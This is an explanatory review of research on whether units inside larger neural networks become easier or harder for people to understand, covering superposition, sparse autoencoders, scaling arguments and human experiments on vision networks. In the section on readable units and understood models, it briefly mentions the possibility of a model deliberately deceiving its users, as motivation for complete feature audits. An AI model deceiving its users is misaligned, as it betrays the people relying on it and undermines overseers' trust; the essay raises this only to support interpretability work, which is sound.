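# Do larger neural networks have units that people understand better or worse?

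## Units, explanations and what counts as scale

A neural network is a program that learns from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It consists of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. These numbers, called activations, come from training rather than design, and a person who looks at a list of several thousand of them learns almost nothing. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to make sense of activations by splitting layers into smaller pieces, called units, and finding out what each unit responds to.

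Networks have grown from a few hundred neurons in the smallest research models to trillions of parameters in the largest language models. Whether this growth makes their units easier or harder for people to understand depends on what counts as a unit, how researchers test understanding, and what has grown.

### Neurons, channels and dictionary features

A neuron is one entry in a layer's list of activations. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a toy case in which the previous layer's activations are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron outputs 0.666. Another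 neuron in the same layer has only negative weights and a sum of about −3.0, so it outputs zero, or "does not fire".

Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. This produces a map, called a channel, that shows where a pattern occurs. Some researchers call the whole channel a neuron, while others use that word for a single position in the map.

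Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most are transformers, in which some layers move information between tokens and other layers, called MLP layers, process each token separately. In a language model, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit of an MLP layer, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way. Each neuron has one activation per token. In many recent models that activation can be positive or negative, and some researchers study the two signs, or poles, separately.

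To guess what a neuron detects, a researcher runs many inputs through the network and looks at those that activate the neuron most. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, did this for InceptionV1, an image classifier. For one family of neurons in an early layer, the top images showed curved edges, with each neuron responding most to a particular angle. This suggested that the neurons were curve detectors, a hypothesis the researchers tested. When they rotated the images, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the one for the next angle started. When they drew artificial curves, the neuron fired only near the expected angle, and it did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. They also used an optimisation procedure to alter an image so that it activated the neuron more, and curves appeared. This last test is useful because a photograph contains many things that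 just happen to accompany a curve, whereas everything in the optimised image is there because it made the neuron fire more.

A neuron's top inputs can mislead because, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, many language-model neurons that look interpretable at their strongest activations also fire for other patterns at lower strength. Inputs also show when a neuron fires but not how it affects the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

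For text, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a very small transformer with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons. One neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text, a mixture that no short description covers. The researchers therefore used a second network to find directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons that register patterns across many of them. Researchers call a direction found this way a dictionary feature. One such feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where it is strongly active. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to the feature,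 and the neuron whose activity follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

A unit that responds to several unrelated things, such as the neuron for citations and Korean, is polysemantic. The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that it was responding to these separately rather than to a shape that cats and cars share, because the optimised images showed distinct whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to study. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

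Superposition is a proposed explanation in which a layer stores more features (properties of the input, such as a curve or a language) than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off between storing more features and limiting interference in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the two most important. When the features were sparse (each usually absent), it stored more of them at overlapping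 angles, since sparse features are rarely active at the same time.

Polysemantic units can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network is right whenever A occurs and otherwise guesses among three tokens, so its average loss (the penalty for uncertain or wrong predictions) is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though no directions overlap.

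Researchers disagree about how common either phenomenon is in current networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that he and Olah misread the InceptionV1 circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In his preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had a single main job, though many of these also responded weakly to a few closely related things. Part of the disagreement is about counting, because, as Tigges and colleagues observe, the label "polysemantic" can depend on what one takes to be a single concept. One neuron in Cammarata's essay first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who sees only the neuron's final state could reasonably count one job or two.

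If superposition does hide features, a sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for recovering them. It is a second network that takes a layer's activations **x** and rebuilds them as a sum:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here each **d**ᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(**x**) is how active that direction is on the current input, and **b** is a constant offset. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total activity of the fᵢ. The autoencoder therefore has to use only a few features at a time from a large set called the dictionary. This objective rewards accuracy and sparsity, not readability, so someone still has to check whether people can understand the resulting features. The procedure also does not yield a true number of features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons, and Anthropic, where they did the work,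 compares the choice of size to a knob that sets the resolution.

Dictionary features became the standard unit for language models after 2023, but researchers have returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse-autoencoder features. Evidence about scale therefore exists for both types of unit, and a trend in one may not appear in the other.

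### Two ways to test understanding

In one test, people study images that activate a unit and then pick which of two new images activates it more. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports experiments of this kind on nine image networks. In the other test, a language model writes a description of the unit, and a language model then tries to predict the unit's activations from the description alone. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) applied this test to all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2.

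When researchers use descriptions to measure how understandable units are, a language model replaces the human reader. This lets them cover every neuron, but the results also depend on how good the model is. OpenAI found that average scores rose with a more capable explainer model, so an increase in scores over the years may reflect only better explainers.

### What can get larger or better

"Larger" and "better" cover at least seven different changes.

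| What grows | What that alters |
|---|---|
| Parameters | The number of learned weights, through more layers, wider layers or both |
| Training data | The number and variety of examples, for a network of any size |
| Training time | How long the same network has trained |
| Task accuracy | How well the network does its job, which a better design can raise at constant size |
| Layer width | The number of neurons in a layer, and so the room for separate features |
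| Depth within one network | Nothing in the network; the comparison is between its early and late layers |
| Dictionary size | Nothing in the network; the autoencoder splits the same activations into more features |

A newer model often differs from an older one in most of these respects at once, so comparing two released models rarely shows which difference mattered. Careful studies test these differences separately. The experiments on nine image networks treated model size and dataset size as separate variables. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the full paper behind OpenAI's announcement, reports separate experiments on the size of the subject model, its training time and the size of the explainer.

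An effect of depth can easily be mistaken for an effect of model size. OpenAI's method for explaining neurons worked poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. If that is the reason, comparing matching layers across models might show a smaller drop in performance or none.

Design can matter more than size. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements from later years, keeping its size and training data the same. He found 99–100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and judged all of them broadly legible. These are one researcher's unblinded judgements in an informal essay, but the contrast is large. Someone who compared only the old network with a bigger modern one could have credited the improvement to scale.

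Networks that use similar amounts of computation can also differ in width. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only some of the blocks on each token, so it can have many more neurons for a similar amount of computation. Elhage and colleagues expect less superposition in such models for that reason. Two networks that use the same amount of computation may therefore differ a good deal in how much room they have for separate features.

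Larger models may also divide concepts more finely. Feucht and Bau discuss the possibility that a small language model has a single feature for text in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A researcher who searches both models for a "capital letters" neuron would then find a worse match in the large one, even though each of its neurons may be easier to describe exactly. Enlarging a dictionary can have a similar effect on the features of an unchanged model.

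### Readable units, understood models and shared concepts

Knowing what a typical unit responds to is only part of understanding a model, which also requires knowing how the units interact and whether together they account for what the network does. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation complete if it accurately reflects the network's function and interpretable if people can follow it, and treats these as separate standards. Completeness matters most for negative claims. Elhage and colleagues argue that being able to list every feature in a model would greatly help people be confident that it will never deliberately deceive its users, because a sample of readable features doesn't show what the others do.

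That list gets longer as models grow. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many MLP neurons a language model needs on each token. The method keeps the most active neurons, sets the rest to zero and finds the smallest number that holds the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model (270 million parameters) to 21.5% in the largest (27 billion). But the total number of neurons rose 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect description of each neuron, someone reading nonstop at one minute per neuron would need about ten days to cover a single token in the smallest model and more than six months in the largest. The number needed per token rose sixfold in Qwen3 and only 1.4-fold in Granite, whose models span a much narrower range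 of sizes.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from the aim of explaining whole models (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025), and so has Anthropic's (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Neither decision is evidence that units have become less readable. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need for interpretability in current safety work.

A separate question is whether a model's concepts are ones that people have. Early layers of InceptionV1 contain neurons that fire when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. These neurons surprised and at first confused Olah and colleagues, who came to see them as a simple way to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The neurons became readable even though the concept was new to the researchers. OpenAI raises the possibility that other neurons represent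 a single concept that people do not understand or have no words for. A low explanation score alone does not show whether a neuron represents such a concept or mixes several ordinary ones. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, is hard to read even though cats' faces and the fronts of cars are familiar to everyone.

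## Reasons to expect scale to help or to hurt

Researchers had theories about how scale affects readability well before they measured it. The best known is a curve that Chris Olah sketched for a talk around 2017. Evan Hubinger described it in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*.

### Olah's curve

The curve plots how interpretable models are against how strong they are. It starts high because very simple models are easy to understand. In a linear regression, for example, each coefficient shows how much one input counts. The curve then drops into a "valley of confused abstractions". On Hubinger's account of Olah's thinking, models in the valley are too weak to express the concept they need, so they use mixtures of cues that only roughly match it. A weak classifier might recognise dogs by brown texture, grass and dark round spots, while a stronger one might have a detector for snouts.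 The curve therefore climbs as models improve. Somewhere around human-level performance it falls again, because models start to use concepts that are still crisp but alien to people.

Olah later asked readers not to take the graph too seriously, calling it a vague intuition that might or might not be true. He based it on informal observations of image models. A model with no hidden layer that classifies handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) is easy to understand, but one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks for digits or small photographs are perhaps slightly easier than the latter. AlexNet, a 2012 photograph classifier, has quite a few neurons that people can interpret, and InceptionV1 seemed to Olah clearer still.

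These networks differ in many ways besides strength. The two photograph classifiers were trained on far more varied images than the digit networks. InceptionV1 is also more accurate than AlexNet with roughly a twelfth of the parameters, so a larger parameter count cannot explain the improvement from AlexNet to InceptionV1.

Olah offered several explanations for the pattern besides confused abstractions. One is overfitting, in which a network memorises details of its training examples. Photograph collections are harder to memorise than digits, so networks trained on them might learn more general features. Another is superposition, in which features share neurons, since a network with more neurons may have less need for sharing. The two could also combine, because a feature that detects one particular training image is almost never active and is therefore well suited to sharing neurons with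 others. The pattern might also be peculiar to vision. Olah suspected a mixture of causes for image models, but thought superposition was the main one in language models, whose features are typically much sparser.

What to scale up depends on which explanation is right. If overfitting makes units hard to understand, more data should help, and a larger network trained on the same data could be worse. If superposition is the cause, the number of neurons matters. If the cause is low accuracy, anything that raises accuracy should help, including a better design at the same size.

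### When a wider layer reduces superposition

Widening a layer should reduce the need for features to share neurons, but only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of neurons. Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons carries 10,000 features, or 10 per neuron. If a layer of 4,000 neurons carries 20,000 features, the ratio falls to 5. If it carries 40,000, the ratio stays at 10, and if it carries 80,000, the ratio rises to 20.

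Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and found that doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features it learned. The number of features per dimension depended on sparsity. Over a wide range of sparsities, features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, two per dimension, and even sparser features packed more tightly.

This proportional growth has to stop when the network runs out of useful features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies that point in the same kind of toy model. Below a critical width, the network represents only some of the features, and extra width lets it represent more. Above that width, it represents every feature, and its error falls in inverse proportion to width. The critical width grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once. So the case for width could hold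 only for networks wider than this.

It is unclear whether language models come near that point. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that internet text contains many rare but useful concepts, so the number of features a model must encode grows with its capacity. As evidence, the paper cites the larger dictionaries that sparse autoencoders need for larger models. This evidence is suggestive, but a dictionary's size is partly the researcher's choice.

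A long tail of rare features could even raise the ratio of features to neurons. Elhage and colleagues borrow a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If each of *n* features is active on a fraction *p* of inputs, a layer needs at least a constant times *n p* log(1/*p*) neurons. The maximum number of features per neuron is therefore proportional to 1/(*p* log(1/*p*)). This expression is about 22 for features active on one input in 100 and about 145, nearly seven times as many, for features active on one input in 1,000. A larger model that mostly adds rare features could therefore go from 10 features per neuron to 20 without more harmful interference.

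The geometry of a layer also allows it to store many features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) consider a layer that must let a weighted sum read off each of *m* features when at most *k* are active at once. They prove that a width proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough. With *k* fixed, doubling the width squares the number of features that fit, but doubling *k* requires about four times the width. These results describe what a layer could store, and training may not find such an arrangement.

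A model's shape can also affect crowding, even when its size is fixed. The post *Scaling laws and superposition* starts from the finding that a transformer's performance depends mostly on its parameter count and only weakly on its shape. The parameter count is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width, so doubling the width at a fixed count leaves a quarter of the layers. Suppose one model has 48 layers of 1,000 neurons and another has 12 layers of 2,000, and both spread the same 480,000 features evenly over their layers. The first stores 10,000 features per layer, or 10 per neuron. The second stores 40,000 per layer, or 20 per neuron, so its layers are more crowded even though they are wider.

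The post treats this as a puzzle. How often a feature occurs depends on the data, so the same features cannot become sparser to suit a model of a different shape. Either equally good models learn different features, or superposition is an incomplete account of how models store features. A commenter suggested another explanation, that layers may be wide enough to hold all the meaningful features with plenty of room left. The post assumes that models operate near capacity. Neither the post nor the comment gives evidence from real models.

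Even a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own may have neurons that people can't understand. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating a set of non-overlapping directions can make neurons polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several features. Suppose the feature "cat" raises two neurons by 1, while "car" raises one of them by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but both neurons react to both cats and cars. Widening the layer would not fix this, although a method that looks for directions instead of individual neurons could.

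### Overlap in real language models

The toy results don't show what happens in models that people use. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined the output matrices of language models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. An output matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model compares its final activations with each row to calculate how likely that token is to come next. The paper treated every token as a feature and its row as that feature's direction.

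They found strong superposition at every size. No row had shrunk to zero, so each model represented its whole vocabulary, typically more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, though the points were too noisy for them to fit a line. The part of the loss that depends on size also fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that their toy model predicts for strong superposition.

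This evidence suggests that larger models have less interference but still have superposition. However, the study takes the number of features to be the size of the vocabulary, which does not grow as a model learns more. With 50,000 tokens, going from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions cuts the number of tokens per dimension from 50 to 25, whatever the model has learned. The study therefore cannot show whether the number of features in the middle of a network grows faster than the number of neurons. It also measures angles between directions, which are of little use for judging whether people can understand a single neuron.

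As a network grows, the overlap between its features can fall while the number of features per neuron rises. Liu and colleagues use a standard formula for packing ν directions into *m* dimensions, in which the largest overlap between any two is at least √((ν − *m*)/(*m*(ν − 1))). This minimum is about 0.030 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. It falls to about 0.015 for 80,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, even though there are twice as many features per neuron. A larger network might then keep its features better separated, which would help anyone trying to recover them with a sparse autoencoder, while its individual neurons became harder to read.

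Designers will also be reluctant to give up superposition, because it can improve performance. Liu and colleagues varied the amount of superposition in toy networks by adjusting their training, and found that among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss. They suggest encouraging superposition so that small models can match larger ones. If developers follow that advice, capable models could have more features sharing each neuron by design.

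### Familiar and unfamiliar concepts

Superposition concerns how a network stores its features. A separate group of arguments concerns which features it learns.

Scale may help because good models may converge on the concepts people use. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, Olah describes finding similar features in different image networks and wonders whether they are basic building blocks of vision. Some of the low-level ones match results from neuroscience. CLIP, an OpenAI model that pairs images with captions, has "multimodal" neurons of a kind that researchers had previously seen only in humans. If such building blocks exist, stronger models should learn more of them. Some larger image models also make human-like decisions, so it seems natural to expect them to have human-like features. But two systems can reach the same decisions in different ways, and a network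 that has human concepts may still spread each of them over many neurons.

One reason to expect scale to hurt is that complex detectors replace simple ones. A few example images are enough to explain an edge detector, but a unit that detects a particular object from a particular side in a particular setting may need many. Complex features are also rarer, which makes them easier to pack into the same neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is why InceptionV1 has a larger share of polysemantic neurons in its later layers. It might also help to explain why the scores of an image network's units can rise early in training and then fall. However, people can easily understand some features that are complex for a network. A dog's head is a complicated arrangement of pixels, but anyone can recognise and name it. Greater complexity should therefore hurt mainly when a feature doesn't match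 a concept that people already have.

Larger language models may draw finer distinctions, which could also make their units harder to explain. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) found that some features split into more specific ones as models grow, while others gain a dedicated neuron only at larger sizes. Even when a specific feature is easy to describe, a random sample of text may contain very few examples of it.

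Units at the far end of Olah's curve represent alien concepts, but each responds consistently to one thing, unlike the muddled units in the valley. People may be able to learn such concepts, as Olah and colleagues did with InceptionV1's detail-and-blur neurons. Hubinger goes further and suggests that the curve's final fall results from relying on an unaided human. With enough help from AI, interpretability might keep rising or level off.

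### Whether large networks have explanations of human size

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that mechanistic explanations of large models can ever be short enough to use. A person can keep in mind an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, while an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, more than a billion times as much. They argue that if so little text could capture what the model does, the model would not have needed to be so large. They expect any short account to leave out edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where safety risks often arise.

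Hendrycks and Hiscott favor studying patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach they call top-down. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists study through large-scale patterns rather than by following molecules. They also cite a case in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

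The best reply was already in Hubinger's 2019 post. Olah accepted that a full explanation of a network might be as long as the source code of the Linux kernel, but thought it could still be faithful and readable. Programmers read the part of the kernel they need without keeping the rest in mind, so a network could have readable units even if its full explanation is very long. A short description of a unit also doesn't imply that the network could have been small, because the description relies on what its reader already knows. For example, "Arabic script" is only two words, but the network had to learn to recognise the script from examples.

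This reply does not address the edge cases. For example, when the dictionary feature for Arabic script is only weakly active, it is mostly responding to other text. If such cases matter more in larger models, an explanation could be readable in every part and still leave out much of what the network does.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) disputes the broader claim that explanations must become uselessly complex as systems grow. Potts argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a good reason to keep trying but a weak basis for a forecast, because people design the training procedure rather than the weights it produces, and complete access to those weights does not make them simpler. Potts also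 concedes that interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer.

On one side, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott, on the other side, consider it an unproven assumption that models contain processes humans can grasp.

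### Observations that would separate the predictions

Nobody can directly count the features in a trained network, so tests of crowding depend on estimates. Readability is easier to measure, but a fall in readability fits several of the arguments. The table lists observations that would help distinguish these arguments, if researchers hold everything else as constant as they can.

| Prediction | Counts for it | Counts against it |
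|---|---|---|
| Wider layers relieve superposition and make neurons readable | As width alone grows, features per neuron fall and neurons respond to fewer unrelated things | Features per neuron hold steady or rise, or they fall and neurons stay mixed |
| Models that decide like people have more human features | Among equally accurate models, those with more human-like errors have more readable units | Human-like errors and readable units show no relation |
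| Stronger models replace mixed heuristics with real distinctions | A better design at the same size raises both accuracy and readability | Accuracy rises while units remain as muddled as before |
| Complex detectors are harder to read than simple ones | Readability falls as units move from edges and textures to objects and situations | People read object detectors as easily as edge detectors |
| Capable models use distinctions that people lack | Hard-to-read units respond consistently to one thing, and people learn to recognise it with practice | Hard-to-read units turn out to mix several familiar things |
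| Short explanations miss more as models grow | Descriptions of a fixed length predict less of a unit's activity in larger models, above all on rare inputs and at weak activations | Such descriptions stay equally accurate on rare inputs and at every strength of activation |

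## Experiments with people on units in vision networks

Most experiments on whether people understand units in image networks use a two-choice task that Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) describe in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better...*

### The two-choice task

Each trial is about one channel. One side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate the channel strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it as little as possible. Between them are two new photographs, one from each extreme. The participant picks the one that should activate the channel strongly, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns the right answer. The network's activations determine which photograph is correct, so nobody has to decide what the channel detects.

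Each trial has two options, so a participant who guesses every time will score about 0.5, which is chance. Scores therefore overstate how often participants know the answer. If someone knows the answer on a share *k* of trials and guesses on the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a score of 0.80 corresponds to knowing the answer on 60% of trials.

Borowski and colleagues tested ten people on InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet). Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as reference images and 82% of the time with synthetic images made by optimisation. Without reference images, they were close to chance. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between laypeople and participants who knew convolutional networks, which suggested that later studies could recruit from the general public.

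These figures are close to an upper limit, because the researchers designed the experiment to get the best performance they could. They used the most extreme photographs available and showed both strongly and weakly activating references, which raised scores. The researchers also said that participants' correct choices often surprised them and that they did not know the reasons for those choices. Three participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

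A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), tested 323 crowd workers and two experts on a different task. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph with different parts covered and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. To do this well, they had to know which part of the photograph mattered. Synthetic images helped people with this task too, but not significantly more than photographs did.

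### Nine networks, old and new

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel used the original task again to compare nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. They chose networks that differ in several ways.

| What differs | Networks compared |
|---|---|
| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
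| Basic building block | ViT-B (a transformer) and ConvNeXt-B (a modern convolutional network) |
| Training data: about 1 million labelled photographs or 400 million images with captions | ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50; ViT-B and CLIP ViT-B |
| Training to resist adversarial changes, which are small alterations to an image designed to fool the network | ResNet-50 and Robust ResNet-50 |

The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it. Convolutional networks have more units in their later layers, so drawing directly from all units would have overrepresented those layers. A network's score is therefore an average that weights each eligible layer equally, however many units it has.

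The participants were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. After some practice, each answered 40 real trials and five obvious ones meant to catch people who were not paying attention. The researchers also discarded the work of anyone who rushed, took too long or nearly always chose the same position on the screen. They recruited until 63 people had passed for each combination of network and type of reference image. Each group of 63 gave 2,520 answers to the real trials, which came to 30 answers from different people for each of the 84 units.

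In total they collected 133,310 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of the responses passed the checks. Of the 43% that failed, about a fifth did so only because the worker had already taken part. All the responses are public as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), a dataset that records each person's choice, confidence and reaction time. Its first release had about 120,000 responses. The researchers hoped others would use the dataset to build automated measures, since testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000.

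With photographs as references, all nine networks had human interpretability scores near 80%, and most differences between them were not statistically significant. Larger networks did not score higher, and neither did networks with more training data or a newer design. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, ranged from about 60% to 85%, but there was no matching trend in their interpretability scores.

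ConvNeXt and ViT scored below GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel see a hint that newer networks have lost interpretability in exchange for accuracy, and on their project page they present GoogLeNet as more interpretable than all eight other networks. Their more cautious statement, that there are no practically relevant differences, has better support. GoogLeNet's small lead could partly come from the choice of layers. Following earlier studies, the researchers sampled only the last layers of each GoogLeNet block, but in the other convolutional networks they also sampled layers inside the blocks.

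The researchers also ranked the networks by how closely their decisions matched human ones and found no link with how well people understood their units. This doesn't support the idea that networks that decide like people have features that people recognise. The units of WideResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with wider layers, were not visibly easier to understand than those of ResNet-50. This goes against the prediction that wider layers make neurons easier to read by reducing superposition, but the comparison covers only one pair of networks.

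Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network on which the researchers tried both. They did not test synthetic images on the two ViTs because there was no generally accepted way to make them for transformers. The usual procedure had been tuned for GoogLeNet, so they wrote a new version that chose its settings separately for each unit. With synthetic images, scores fell as the networks' accuracy rose. Scores were generally poor, but Robust ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than every other network except GoogLeNet. One likely reason is that the optimisation procedure can activate an ordinary network with patterns that look like noise to people, and adversarial training removes some of these patterns. Robust ResNet-50 may therefore have scored higher more because the pictures of its units were better than because the units themselves were easier to understand.

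### Early and late layers

A network's average score can stay the same if some layers become easier to understand while others become harder. To check for this, the researchers correlated each layer's average score with its depth. In seven networks the correlation was weak, between −0.16 and 0.28, and not significant. It was 0.39 in CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.64 in CLIP ViT-B, so people understood the later layers of these two networks better than the early ones.

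Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to understand and early layers harder. The comparison is fairly direct, since both CLIP networks have counterparts of the same design that learned from about a million images and show little trend across layers. But the CLIP networks also learned from captions instead of labels. Captions describe objects and scenes, which might push the last layers towards concepts that people can name, whatever the number of images. Separating the two explanations would require training CLIP networks on datasets of different sizes.

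This result also suggests that complex detectors are not always harder to understand than simple ones. Later layers generally respond to more complex things, but in the CLIP networks their units were easier to understand than those in earlier layers. In the other seven networks, depth made little difference.

### Harder images

The scores near 80% come from an easy version of the task. For each unit, the researchers ranked the ImageNet training photographs by how strongly they activated it. They took the reference images from the top 180 and the strongly activating test photographs from the next 20. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so all 200 are in roughly the top 0.02%.

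They then made the task harder for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50. The reference images stayed at the extremes, but the strongly activating test photograph now came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating one moved away from the extreme in the same way. The 99th percentile is still a strong activation, but about 12,800 training photographs activate the unit more strongly, compared with about 200 in the easy version.

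Scores fell sharply at the 99th percentile and continued to fall at lower percentiles. When the researchers made the task harder with synthetic references, participants scored close to chance. Because of an oversight, some units differed between levels of difficulty, but the result was the same for the 63 units that all levels shared.

The harder version could be unfair if a unit responds most strongly to one thing and moderately to another, because the reference images would not prepare people for the test photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reply that activations do not fall into separate groups. They plotted the activations of 15 random GoogLeNet units, and each distribution had a single peak with a smooth tail. This rules out a clean split, but what a unit responds to could still change gradually as its activation falls, as it does in the dictionary feature for Arabic script.

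The 80% figure shows that people can often recognise the photographs that activate a unit most, but not that they know what the unit does on the other images it responds to. A unit's score on the easy task was also a poor guide to how far its score would drop, so high easy scores don't reliably identify the units that people understand well overall.

The harder tests don't show how adding parameters affects whether people understand units, because the networks they compared, ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50, have similar designs and sizes. If units in larger networks were more likely to respond to the same thing at moderate strength as at their peak, the easy task would miss most of that improvement, because it tests only peak responses.

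### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

Thirty answers give only a rough estimate of a single unit's score. If the true score is 0.80, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 30) ≈ 0.07, so about 95% of measured scores would fall between 0.66 and 0.94. Two units that score 0.73 and 0.87 could easily be equally understandable.

Averages over 84 units are much more precise. In a pilot study on GoogLeNet and Robust ResNet-50, with the researchers and their lab colleagues as participants, the scores of individual units had a standard deviation of about 0.15. The standard error of a network's average is then 0.15/√84 ≈ 0.016, and that of the difference between two networks is about 0.023. A difference of 10 percentage points would very likely be significant, but one of 3 points usually would not, especially after the researchers' correction for comparing 36 pairs of networks.

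Before the main experiment, the researchers decided that a difference of 10 points would be practically relevant and calculated that they needed about 86 units per network to detect one. Their result is therefore good evidence against a large effect within the range they tested, but they could have missed a small one. A later survey used an image-similarity program instead of human participants. Its companion page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, describes the 2023 comparison as "a noisy average over a few units for a few models".

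A small effect could matter over a wider range of network sizes. If every tenfold increase in parameters added 3 points, the 13-fold increase from GoogLeNet to ConvNeXt-B would add 3.4 points, which the study could easily have missed. Going from ConvNeXt-B to the 22-billion-parameter vision transformer that Google researchers had trained by 2023 would add another 7 points. The data cannot exclude such a trend, but they provide no evidence for it, and the slightly lower scores of the newest networks point the other way.

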